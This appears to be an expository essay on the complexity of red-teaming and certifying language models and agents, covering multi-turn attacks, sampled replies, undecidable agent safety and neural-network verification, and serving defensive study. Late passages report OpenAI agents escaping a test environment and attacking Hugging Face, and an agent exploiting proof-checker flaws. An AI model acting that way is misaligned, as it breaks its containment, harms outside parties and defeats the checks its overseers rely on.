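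On ∃x₁∀y∃x₂(x₂ = y), the algorithm starts with x₁ = 0 and y = 0 and finds that x₂ = 0 works. It saves a 1 for that branch, moves to y = 1 and finds that x₂ = 1 works. Both values of y succeed, so the formula is true. At any moment the memory holds one value per variable, at most one saved result per quantifier, and the intermediate work for evaluating the matrix. With 100 variables, the algorithm may have to evaluate the matrix about 10^30 times, but it needs only a few hundred bits to track its position in the search.

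The second half starts from an arbitrary algorithm M that uses at most s bits of memory on its input. A *configuration* is a complete record of M's memory, its place in the program and the location it is reading at one moment. Each configuration takes N bits to write down, where N is proportional to s, so there are at most 2^N of them. M is deterministic, so if it returned to an earlier configuration, it would repeat itself forever and never accept. If M accepts its input, it therefore does so within 2^N steps.

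Let φₖ(C, D) be true exactly when M gets from configuration C to configuration D in at most 2^k steps. Whether M accepts is then the question whether φ_N holds between the starting configuration and the accepting one. For k = 0, the formula has to express that C and D are equal or that D follows from C in a single step. One step changes only a few bits around the location that M is reading, so a short formula can check it. For larger k, a run of 2^k steps has a midpoint E, which suggests

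φₖ(C, D) = ∃E [φₖ₋₁(C, E) ∧ φₖ₋₁(E, D)].

This is correct but far too long. Each level contains two copies of the level below, so φₖ contains 2^k copies of φ₀. MIT's *PSPACE-Complete problems, Complexity as Games*, a set of lecture slides, shows the standard remedy, which is to let a universal quantifier range over the two halves:

φₖ(C, D) = ∃E ∀X ∀Y [((X, Y) = (C, E) ∨ (X, Y) = (E, D)) → φₖ₋₁(X, Y)].

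In words, there is a midpoint E such that the shorter formula holds for both halves. For any other pair X, Y, the condition before the arrow is false, so the implication is true. The shorter formula now appears only once. Each level adds a number of symbols proportional to N, and there are N levels, so the length grows as N². If a configuration takes 1,000 bits, each level introduces 3,000 variables and the whole formula has about three million, instead of 2^1000 copies of φ₀.

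This formula describes an argument between two players about a computation that neither could replay. The existential player claims that M accepts and names the configuration halfway through the run. The universal player picks the half that looks wrong, the existential player names the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 1,000 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which anyone can check. If M does not accept, then at least one half is false whatever midpoint the existential player names, and a careful universal player can always pick it.

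The number of rounds has to grow with N for this to work. A conversation capped at ten turns, with freely chosen replies, stays at a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy no matter how long its messages are.

The turn-taking format of a chat does not make the problem easier, though. *Hive is PSPACE-Hard* (2025), a paper about a board game, notes that QBF remains PSPACE-complete when the quantifiers strictly alternate and both the first and the last are ∃. If one player would move twice in a row, a variable that the matrix ignores can be inserted between the two moves as the other player's turn. The model's final reply can be another ignored variable. Any QBF can therefore be turned into a conversation in which each message and each reply carries one bit and the judge computes the matrix from the transcript. The construction does require a second party that can reply with either bit.

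### Replies from a known deterministic model

When a model has fixed weights and uses greedy decoding, the attacker's messages determine its replies. The first reply is a function of x₁, the second is a function of x₁ and x₂, and so on. Chaining one copy of the model's circuit per turn gives a single circuit C(x₁, …, xₖ), and the attacker's question becomes whether ∃x₁…∃xₖ C(x₁, …, xₖ) = 1. This formula has no universal quantifier, so as long as the number of turns is polynomial, the problem stays in NP and certification stays in coNP, as for a single prompt.

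An adaptive strategy does no better than a fixed script here. Suppose an attacker has a successful rule for choosing each message based on the replies so far. They can follow it once, write down the messages they sent, and send the same messages next time. The model will give the same replies, so the script will succeed too.

The same fact holds in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) recalls that finding a plan of polynomial length is NP-complete when every action has a known effect, because anyone can check a proposed plan by simulating it. Without the bound on length, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete even with no opponent, a result that *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) credits to Bylander.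 That result concerns very long computations, so it does not support the idea that an opponent's replies make conversations hard.

Multi-turn attacks on deterministic models can still be useful. Reading the replies helps an attacker find a script, and some harmful outputs may only be reachable through several turns. Neither benefit adds a quantifier, because the first concerns the search for a script and the second concerns the set of inputs.

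### Sampled replies to one prompt

A model that samples can give different replies to the same message, so a prompt may work on one run and fail on another. Feng and Stiller, whose results for deterministic models appear above, represent the sampler's randomness as a tape of m fair random bits. The leak probability q(p) of a prompt p is the fraction of the 2^m tapes on which the judge flags the output. The attacker wants a prompt with q(p) > τ, where τ is the highest leak probability the developer will tolerate.

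If τ = 0, a prompt together with one bad tape is a short witness, and the problem is NP-complete as before. If τ is positive, checking a prompt requires counting its bad tapes. Suppose the formula is (x ∨ y₁) ∧ (¬x ∨ y₁ ∨ y₂), where the prompt sets x and the tape sets y₁ and y₂. With x = 0 the formula reduces to y₁, which holds on two of the four tapes. With x = 1 it reduces to y₁ ∨ y₂, which holds on three. If τ = 1/2, only x = 1 is an exploit. Four tapes are easy to list, but a reply that uses 200 random bits has more than 10^60 possible tapes.

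The class PP captures this kind of counting. It contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of the outcomes of an efficient random computation are accepting. Feng and Stiller's proof of Theorem 3 uses one extra coin flip to convert any rational threshold into such a majority question. On heads, the computation draws a tape and accepts if the output leaks. On tails, it accepts on a fixed number of outcomes, chosen to move the threshold to one half. In the example, a prompt needs at least three leaking tapes out of four, so the tails branch accepts on two of its four outcomes. The prompt x = 1 then has 3 + 2 = 5 accepting outcomes out of eight, which is a majority, and x = 0 has 2 + 2 = 4, which is not.

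A machine can decide whether a bad prompt exists by guessing the prompt and asking the majority question of an *oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that answers questions in PP instantly. The class of problems solvable this way is NP^PP. By Theorem 4, deciding whether some prompt exceeds the threshold is complete for NP^PP, and certifying that none does is complete for the complementary class coNP^PP. This holds for every fixed rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1. In the hard instances, unlike the deterministic ones, the prompt sets only part of the formula's assignment and the tape sets the rest.

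NP^PP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy and lies inside PSPACE. A game with one sampled reply is therefore at least as hard, in the worst case, as a game with any fixed number of alternations. Sampling also weakens the attacker's evidence, because even checking exactly whether a given prompt leaks more than half the time is PP-complete.

Much of this difficulty comes from the exact threshold. Suppose instead that either some prompt has a leak probability above τ + g or every prompt is at or below τ − g, and write g = 1/k. Given a prompt, a checker can then draw k² replies and compare the leak rate with τ. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−2), about 14%, and repeating the test lowers it further. For a gap of five percentage points, k is 20, so 400 replies are enough. Under this promise, the attack problem drops from NP^PP to promise-MA, which resembles NP except that the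 checker may toss coins. Feng and Stiller prove that the problem is complete for promise-MA even at τ = 1/2 and g = 1/6.

A real model may not leave such a gap, and the method is efficient only when the gap is wide. A developer who tolerates one leak in a billion replies needs g to be below 10^-9, which puts k² above 10^18.

The difficulty of certification also depends on how the model uses its random bits. If the model computes a short table of possible answers and their probabilities, then draws from it once at the end, anyone can add up the probabilities of the flagged answers. Certification then falls back into coNP, even at an exact threshold. A moderation model that samples one word from "allow" and "block" fits this description if the computed table matches the actual sampler. A chatbot writing a paragraph does not, because it uses each sampled word to compute the next.

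### Sampled replies over many turns

When the attacker can react to each sampled reply, existential choices alternate with random ones. *Games against nature* (Papadimitriou, 1985) introduced games of this kind, in which one player plans and the other moves at random. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes the corresponding formula problem, stochastic satisfiability (SSAT). The existential player chooses x₁, a fair coin sets x₂, the existential player chooses x₃ after seeing x₂, and so on. The problem is to decide whether the best strategy satisfies the formula with probability at least 1/2.

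A small change to the recursive algorithm for QBF solves this. The algorithm returns the larger of the two results at a variable the player controls, and their average at a random variable. Each result is a fraction that takes about n bits to write down, and the algorithm stores at most one per level, so the memory remains polynomial. If a coin replaces the opponent in the security question, the result is 1 if x₂ comes after y and 1/2 if x₂ comes before y.

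SSAT is also as hard as QBF, even though the replies are random instead of adversarial. The reduction replaces the universal player's choices in a QBF game with fair coin flips. If the existential player had a strategy that won against every sequence of replies, that strategy now wins with probability 1. If every strategy lost to some sequence, every strategy now wins with probability below 1, since that sequence may come up. The reduction then adds a coin flip that makes the existential player lose on tails. The best probability of winning is now exactly 1/2 if the QBF was true and less than 1/2 if it was false. Solving SSAT distinguishes these two cases, so SSAT is PSPACE-complete. The corresponding model replies to each message with a random bit and, after the last turn, produces harmful text if all the bits together satisfy the formula.

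With one extra coin, the two cases may differ by only a minute probability. Promising a larger gap does not help here, although it did for a single prompt. Feigenbaum reports that the games still capture all of PSPACE if the best probability is guaranteed to be either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. A stronger theorem shows that, for any ε < 1, every problem in PSPACE reduces to SSAT instances whose value is either 1 or less than 2^(−n^ε), where n is the number of variables. With 10,000 variables and ε = 1/2, the task is to distinguish an attacker who always wins from one whose best chance is below 2^(−100).

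The two settings differ in what the attacker has to hand over. For a single prompt, the prompt is the whole attack, and a checker can run it 400 times. For a long conversation the attack is a strategy, which may be too large to send. (Interactive proofs get round this by having the attacker play live.)

Practical red-teaming research uses the same formalism. *There are Levels to It* (2025) models multi-turn red-teaming as a Markov decision process, a system with states, actions and random transitions between states. The attacker's messages are the actions, and the model's replies determine the transitions. An algorithm can find the best strategy in polynomial time if the input lists every state. But the state of a conversation includes everything said so far, and a twenty-turn chat has too many possible histories to list. The input instead describes the states indirectly, through the model's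 circuit, and for such compact descriptions the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is polynomial.

The planning results of Littman and colleagues separate the effect of adapting from the effect of strategy size. In compactly described domains with random effects, finding a good fixed sequence of actions is NP^PP-complete, and so is finding a good conditional plan of polynomial size. The problem reaches PSPACE only when the plan may be arbitrarily large. An attacker's ability to react therefore does not raise the complexity class by itself, and whether strategies larger than polynomial size should count at all depends on what attackers can carry out.

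### Replies that an opponent chooses

QBF best fits the last case, where a defender picks each reply to frustrate the attacker. The attacker then needs a strategy that wins whatever the defender does.

Some methods for training safer models do use two players. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker picks a prompt and the defender picks a reply after seeing it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sets up a similar game in which one player maximises a safety reward that the other minimises. It proves that the defender's reply to every prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply from the equilibrium defender, an attacker could send it every time and push the reward down to −1. A defender that answers everything safely would do better, which contradicts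 the equilibrium.

This argument assumes that every prompt has a safe reply and that the defender can give it. It does not show that training reaches the equilibrium. Once training stops, the developer freezes the weights, so the defender no longer chooses anything. The deployed model is again a fixed function, with or without coin flips, and falls under one of the cases above.

The option to refuse can also make the game trivial. If the defender may answer "I can't help with that" at every turn, and such answers are never harmful, the attacker has no winning strategy. The trusted output filter made the design problem trivial in the same way. For the game to be as hard as QBF, the rules must prevent the defender from always refusing safely, for instance by counting an unhelpful answer as a loss, so that each permitted reply commits the defender to something that may matter later. A human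 agent who handles refund requests under a company policy is in roughly that position.

According to *Class Description*, an entry in a catalogue of complexity classes, Papadimitriou also observed that games combining existential, universal and random moves still give exactly PSPACE. A conversation with a sampled model in which a human moderator sometimes steps in would be a game of this type.

A string fixed before the conversation starts can serve as the opponent. Suppose a deterministic model has a secret string of k bits in its system prompt and reveals the i-th bit in its i-th reply. The attacker does not know the string and wants one strategy that succeeds for every possible string. Such a strategy would also beat any live opponent who chose each bit after reading the attacker's latest message. If some live opponent could defeat it, a system prompt containing the bits that opponent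 played would defeat it too. Whether such a strategy exists is therefore a full QBF, even though the model is deterministic.

An unknown system prompt is the most natural setting in which the conversation view holds without sampling, because many attackers do not know the prompt. But the question in this setting is whether the attacker has a strategy guaranteed to work against every possible prompt. The developer knows the prompt and cares whether any script works against the model as deployed, and that question is still in NP. Proving that no strategy beats every possible prompt would not rule out a script that happens to beat the actual one.

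An attacker who cannot read the replies needs one script that works against every string. The claim that such a script exists has the form ∃∀. Planning researchers call the script a *conformant* plan, and *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) cites a 2002 result by Turner that finding one of polynomial length is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a successful attack exists over polynomially many turns, and in each case the problem is complete for the class given.

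| Replies come from | Script fixed in advance | Each message may depend on earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| A known deterministic model | NP | NP |
| Sampling, with success measured against a threshold between 0 and 1 | NP^PP | PSPACE |
| An opponent, or a model with settings the attacker does not know | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |

A single prompt belongs in the middle column because it has no earlier reply to depend on. The middle row also requires a positive threshold. At a threshold of zero, the random bits count as part of the attacker's input, so every quantifier is ∃ and the problem is again in NP for any polynomial number of turns.

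### Neither side has a short proof

In the cases that do reach PSPACE, the classification does not readily explain the gap between attack and certification. Certifying a game means showing that the attacker has no winning strategy, which the recursive evaluator can decide by solving the original problem and reversing the answer. PSPACE is thus *closed under complement*, meaning that if a problem is in PSPACE, so is the same problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged. When attack is PSPACE-complete, certification is PSPACE-complete too.

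The formulas have the same symmetry. Negating ∃x₁∀y∃x₂ φ gives ∀x₁∃y∀x₂ ¬φ, another QBF of about the same length. For a single prompt, the corresponding swap takes a problem from NP to coNP, and nobody knows an efficient way to convert the problems of one class into those of the other. For long games, relabelling the players is an efficient conversion.

For two of the three sources of replies, PSPACE-completeness gives good grounds for believing that long adaptive exchanges are harder than single prompts, and one can argue that it was only meant to show this. But it makes both red-teaming and certification harder, and the asymmetry between them that the single-prompt formulas expressed disappears.

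The evidence for an exploit also changes. Against an opponent, an exploit is a strategy, which can be written out in full as a tree. The root holds the attacker's opening message, and each possible reply leads to a branch that holds the attacker's next message. If each reply has two possibilities, there are 2^k branches after k replies, which is about a million for twenty replies and a trillion for forty. Actual replies have far more than two possibilities. If the attacker has no winning strategy, the defender has one, and it is a tree of the same kind. So the proof that an exploit exists and the proof that none exists may both be exponentially large.

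Many strategies still have short descriptions. The winning strategy for the security questions is "give the answer to the question you were asked", however many questions there are. It is unlikely that every winnable game has such a strategy. If every one did, the attacker's claim would become "there is a small circuit that beats every sequence of replies", which has the form ∃∀, and PSPACE would equal Σ₂ᵖ. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* reports a related 1994 theorem by Selman about universal plans, which prescribe an action for every situation. If small universal plans that generate minimal plans always existed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

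Even a short description of the attacker's strategy would not give a quick proof that it works. *Constructing Conditional Plans by a Theorem-Prover* (2011) shows that finding conditional plans of polynomial size is outside NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its first level. A conditional plan has to work in every contingency, and there may be exponentially many contingencies to check.

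For the same reason, a successful transcript proves less here than it does for a single prompt. Suppose the model asked question 0, the attacker answered 0 and the model revealed the account details. An attacker who always copies the question and a script that always answers 0 would both have produced this transcript. Copying wins every time, but the script loses whenever the model asks question 1.

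How much that matters depends on the claim. Against a known deterministic model, the transcript is proof, because the same messages will work again. Against a sampled model, it proves that the probability of harm is above zero, which refutes a promise of zero. To refute a promise of "less than one in ten", the attacker can run the same strategy in a few hundred fresh conversations and report how often it succeeded, provided that its true success rate is well above one in ten. The developer can't support the promise in the same way, because failed attacks by one strategy are little evidence about the others. So in long conversations with sampled models, the attacker can still produce evidence that the developer cannot match, even though attack and certification belong to the same complexity class. Repetition does not help the attacker against an opponent who chooses the replies, because an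 opponent who lost a hundred times with question 0 may still win with question 1.

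## Agents without a fixed limit on time or memory

Turning a model into the circuit C required limits on the length of the input and the length of the run. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a code interpreter, stores notes and stops when it judges its task finished. It may have neither limit. On a third view, QBF understates the difficulty of certifying such a system, because no algorithm can settle the question in general, however much time and memory it has. *SoK* (2025), a paper on the permissions people give to agents, argues that predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action on an arbitrary input is equivalent to the *halting problem*. It concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance.

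The halting problem is to decide from a program's text whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936, in a slightly different form, that no algorithm can do this for every program.

### Quantifiers without a length limit

Let R(a, w) be a test that always finishes, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. A Σ₁ statement has the form ∃w R(a, w), and a Π₁ statement has the form ∀w R(a, w). In both, w ranges over all finite strings. NP and coNP have the same two forms, but the length of w must be polynomial in the length of a, and R must run in polynomial time. The superscript p in Σ₂ᵖ marks these restrictions.

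If prompts have at most 17,000 bits, a search through all of them would eventually end, though it would take impractically long. Without a length limit, there are infinitely many prompts to try, so a search that has found nothing so far never proves that no prompt works. The statement "this program stops" is Σ₁, and its witness is the number of steps after which the program stops. The statement "this program runs forever" is Π₁, and Turing's theorem implies that no system of checkable certificates, short or long, covers every program that runs forever. Σ₁ and Π₁ are therefore provably different, whereas NP ≠ coNP is still a conjecture.

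A language model alone does not raise this problem. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with finite-precision arithmetic cannot reproduce every Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. It cannot even evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length. They then combined two such transformers with a loop, a few simple tools and an unlimited memory. One transformer decides whether to stop, the other works out the machine's next step, and a tool writes the result to memory. For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind reproduces it.

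Qiao and colleagues constructed those transformers for the purpose, and trained models are less exact. When they ran GLM4.5-air as an agent on arithmetic problems with 1 to 30 operations, it answered 83% correctly. A code interpreter largely avoids such errors because it reliably executes whatever program the model writes.

### Safety is Π₁

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) defines Viol(P, x, s) as true when program P, run on input x for s steps, has done something forbidden. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps. P is unsafe if ∃x∃s Viol(P, x, s), which is a Σ₁ statement whose witness is an exploit x and a step count s. P is safe if ∀x∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), which is a Π₁ statement.

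The proof that no algorithm sorts all programs into safe and unsafe starts from a program Q that does something forbidden. For any machine e, it constructs a program Pₑ that first simulates e and then, if the simulation stops, behaves like Q. Pₑ does harm if and only if e stops, so an algorithm that decided safety for every program would solve the halting problem. The argument assumes that the simulation does no harm and does not prevent the harm that follows. An agent that must finish a long calculation before it acts fits this description.

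Improving the attacker does not remove the problem. Kang and Kim consider a loop in which a statistical model proposes candidate exploits and an exact check tests each one. The loop returns "yes" when a candidate works and "no" when its budget runs out. Every "yes" is correct, but for any computable proposer and any computable budget, the loop returns "no" on infinitely many unsafe programs. If it made only finitely many such mistakes, a table of them could be used to correct its answers, and the corrected loop would decide safety, which no program can do. The proof does not depend on the proposer's quality, so it applies both to a program that tries every string in order and to a model trained on every exploit ever found.

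A loop can be wrong about infinitely many programs and still be wrong rarely. Only finitely many programs have ever run, so a loop could be right about all of them without contradicting the result.

Kang and Kim use this framework to compare two events of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, many with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The claim that a statement has a proof is Σ₁, and the proof is its witness. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and an exact check kept those that worked, so both were successful Σ₁ searches. The mathematicians wanted a Σ₁ statement to be true, while the defenders wanted the Π₁ statement that there was no way out. When a search for a proof fails,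 mathematicians lose only the effort spent on it, but the defenders relied on their record of passed tests.

This explains, without relying on undecidability, why the same kind of search helped one group and harmed the other. An environment with finitely many exits, one of them unexamined, fails in the same way. Kang and Kim concede that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to a real machine, since n bits of memory allow at most 2ⁿ states. They reply that n is in the billions, so checking every state is as impossible for a defender as it would be if there were infinitely many. That is true, but the practical difficulty then comes from the number of states, which the finite classes already account for.

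### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. They propose that developers avoid the problem by building only systems that are guaranteed to stop.

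A judge could in principle check an ordinary neural network's output on all 2^L inputs of L bits, so its alignment is decidable, though checking every input is impractical. Melo and colleagues prefer to filter each output through the judge, as in the trusted filter described earlier, but an agent that runs in a loop may never produce an output to filter. Each call to the model ends after a fixed number of tokens, but the program that makes the calls may run forever. They propose adding a counter that ends the whole run, or a parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state. They acknowledge that guaranteeing the system will stop makes its alignment decidable but doesn't make it aligned.

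Safety can be undecidable even for an agent that always stops. For example, suppose a program takes a number x, simulates machine e for x steps, and prints something harmful if e has stopped by then. The program stops on every input, but it is safe only if e runs forever, which is undecidable in general. The input length therefore also needs a limit, as in the example with L bits.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) rejects the proposal in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, though PSPACE-hard in the worst case, but wants a guarantee that covers all finite systems because a system that rewrites itself may turn into a different one. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure, which rules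 out a general method for providing this guarantee.

The objection applies to anyone who wants one method to cover machines of every size, but not to a developer who sets a maximum size, because that leaves only finitely many configurations. It does show that the proposal of Melo and colleagues works only if the system cannot rewrite its own counter.

Gumbau Mezquita also studies self-modification, modeled as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This does not follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and the rule always produces a program that gives no answer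 on any input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the current version is safe, but the inference assumes that we already know this.

The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a harmless program prints a number e, and the rule replaces that program with Pₑ from the proof above. The next version is then safe only if program number e runs forever. So whether the conclusion holds depends on which changes a system can make to itself. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem may not apply if the set of permitted changes is small and fixed, and treats whether any particular system goes wrong as an empirical question.

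### A theorem about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep a system within its owner's policy.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that should also be blocked. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement it never accepts, whatever proof it receives.

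The proof uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt, which limits how far x can be compressed. The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of such a statement for n equal to one billion. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, find the first one the checker accepts for this n, and print the x it is about. That program needs about 30 bits to store n and a fixed amount of other code, so it is far shorter than a billion bits. But it prints x, which contradicts the statement.

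Vassilev's proof shows that the checker cannot confirm that certain prompts are incompressible, and the policy already blocks those prompts. It does not show that some prompts will evade any policy, as Vassilev concludes. A rule that blocks every prompt is finite and lets no prompt through, although it makes the system useless.

A second version of the theorem covers real systems with finite context windows, and its proof has another gap. If n is large enough, no prompt that fits in the window satisfies the statement, so the statement is false. The proof still treats the checker's failure to accept it as a failure to accept a true statement.

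*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a more explicit version. Here x records one input, the system's output and the policy, P(x) means that the output complies, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. For large n, no sound proof system can prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. But P(x) alone may still be easy to prove. If the policy forbids the letter z, anyone can check a million random letters by reading them, even though nobody can prove that no short program prints them. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which assumes that such proofs exist.

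NIST draws on Vassilev's result to recommend constantly searching for new exploits, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly. The long record of successful attacks supports this advice better than the theorem does.

### What a limit changes

The table gives the complexity of certifying a deterministic agent with deterministic tools, where the attacker supplies an input of polynomial length at the start. In each case the problem is complete for the class given.

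| Limit on the agent | Is there an exploit? | Is there no exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many steps | NP | coNP |
| Polynomial memory, any number of steps | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| None | Σ₁ | Π₁ |

With a limit on steps, we can chain copies of the model's circuit as before. For the model with eight billion weights, 10,000 calls of 1,000 tokens each would give a circuit of about 10^20 gates, but the question is still ∃x C(x) = 1. A limit on memory alone also makes the question decidable, because the agent must eventually stop or repeat a state, as in the proof that QBF is PSPACE-complete.

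*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a bounded case in which each of the language model's actions depends only on the current state. Model checking, which systematically explores the reachable states, was feasible but slow, mainly because the language model took a long time to choose each action.

Unlimited time and memory are more realistic assumptions than unlimited prompt length, which no deployed system allows. Developers usually cap the length of a run, but an agent that can save files, start copies of itself or schedule its next run may continue past that cap. A safety certificate that depends on a limit therefore requires the limit to cover the whole system, including any outside storage the agent can reach. The certificate no longer applies if the developer raises the limit, because an agent that is safe for 10,000 steps may do harm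 at step 10,001. No algorithm can compute, for every program, a number of steps after which a run without harm proves that the program is safe.

The theorems also assume that the program is arbitrary. That suits a hosting company that wants one test for every agent its customers upload, but not a developer who wants to certify a single agent. The problem is still undecidable for a single agent if it has no limits on time or memory and runs any code it finds in a prompt, because predicting its behaviour for every prompt means deciding whether arbitrary code stops. The claim in *SoK* is correct for this case. But a defender can often block a harmful action when the agent attempts it, without having predicted it from the prompt.

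### A proof for one agent

Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim describe the usual kind of proof, which relies on an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that excludes harm.

Suppose an agent can spend money only through a payment tool, which keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would take the total above $100. The total starts at zero, and each step either leaves it unchanged or raises it to at most $100. The agent therefore never spends more than $100, however long it runs and whatever the model writes. The proof doesn't require knowing the model's weights, and it holds even if nobody can tell whether the agent will ever stop. The proof is this simple because every payment passes through one small component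 with an exact rule, whereas there is no comparably exact rule for recognising fake news.

Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given formal theory. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the theory and does harm if it finds one. The program is safe if the theory is consistent, but Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the program is safe. A developer has little reason to build an agent like that.

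A more practical worry is whether the proof applies to the system in use. Kang and Kim list four conditions for this: the proof checker must be sound, the theory must be consistent, the formal definition of harm must match the intended one, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system. Proof checkers do sometimes fail the first condition. One 2026 release of Lean fixed three flaws reported by OpenAI, and an OpenAI agent had already used one of them to derive a contradiction in two different ways. The payment proof fails the fourth condition if the agent can also reach a credit card saved in the browser. According to Kang and Kim, the July breach was a failure of this kind, because the agents would still have escaped even with a valid proof about the testers' model of the environment.

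## Why trained networks may not be worst cases

The hardness proofs use networks whose weights are chosen to encode a formula. A trained network gets its weights from gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce errors on examples, and no theorem shows that the resulting weights encode a hard formula. Unless P = NP, NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but a method could still be fast on every network anybody wants to deploy.

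A certificate has to cover all inputs because the attacker chooses the input. But the developer usually chooses the network, and can pick an architecture, a size and a training method that make certification easier. The worst case over networks may therefore matter less to a developer than the worst case over inputs.

The collision-avoidance networks from *Reluplex* are good evidence for this view. Early attempts to settle the standard questions about them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each.

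### Bounds, stable units and branches

A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either finds a bad input or proves that there is none. Many complete verifiers begin with a quick attack, since finding a bad input settles the question. If the attack fails, the verifier computes bounds on the numbers inside the network, looks for ReLUs whose input cannot change sign, and splits the remaining ReLUs into cases.

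Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 4, and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = h₂ − h₁, and the judge flags any positive y.

The simplest bounds are intervals. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the upper bound of each term with a positive weight and the lower bound of each term with a negative weight. The first sum, x₁ + x₂ + 1, lies between 1 and 9, so the first ReLU never receives a negative number. It is *stable*, and the verifier can replace it with the exact linear expression h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1. The second sum, x₁ − x₂, lies between −4 and 4, so the second ReLU is *unstable*, and the intervals show only that h₂ lies between 0 and 4. Therefore y is at most 4 − 1 = 3, which doesn't rule out a positive output. The bound is loose because it combines h₂ = 4, which requires x₁ = 4,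 with h₁ = 1, which requires x₁ = 0.

A better bound keeps track of the inputs. Between −4 and 4, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (−4, 0) to (4, 4), so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Substituting this into the output gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2 − (x₁ + x₂ + 1) = 1 − x₁/2 − 3x₂/2,

which is at most 1. The bound reaches 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 0. If the verifier runs the real network on that input, it gets y = −1, so this isn't an exploit, but the question is still open.

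The verifier now branches on the unstable ReLU. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = −2x₂ − 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = −x₁ − x₂ − 1. In both cases y is at most −1, so these two short calculations rule out a positive output for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

A network with n unstable ReLUs may have 2ⁿ cases, but a verifier rarely needs to check them all. It splits one ReLU, recomputes the bounds in each half, and drops any half whose bound already excludes harm. Fixing one ReLU also tightens the bounds in later layers, which can make other ReLUs stable. A smaller input region can also make ReLUs stable. If x₁ ranges only from 3 to 4 and x₂ from 0 to 1, then x₁ − x₂ is at least 2, so both ReLUs are stable and the verifier doesn't need to split either.

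One failed case can also eliminate many others, since a contradiction among a few ReLUs excludes every case in which those ReLUs have the same settings. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) uses this to prove that its method needs only polynomially many rounds when the numbers of layers and inputs are fixed. But the exponent in the bound grows quickly. It is 21 for three layers and five inputs, so the bound is of no practical use for images, which have thousands of inputs.

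### The limit on relaxing one layer at a time

The bound of 1 in the example is the best possible for verifiers that replace each layer's nonlinear step with a convex region containing it. For the unstable ReLU above, the smallest such region is the triangle with corners (−4, 0), (0, 0) and (4, 4). In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues proved that the same optimum limits all of these verifiers, whether they bound the network directly or solve a dual optimisation problem.

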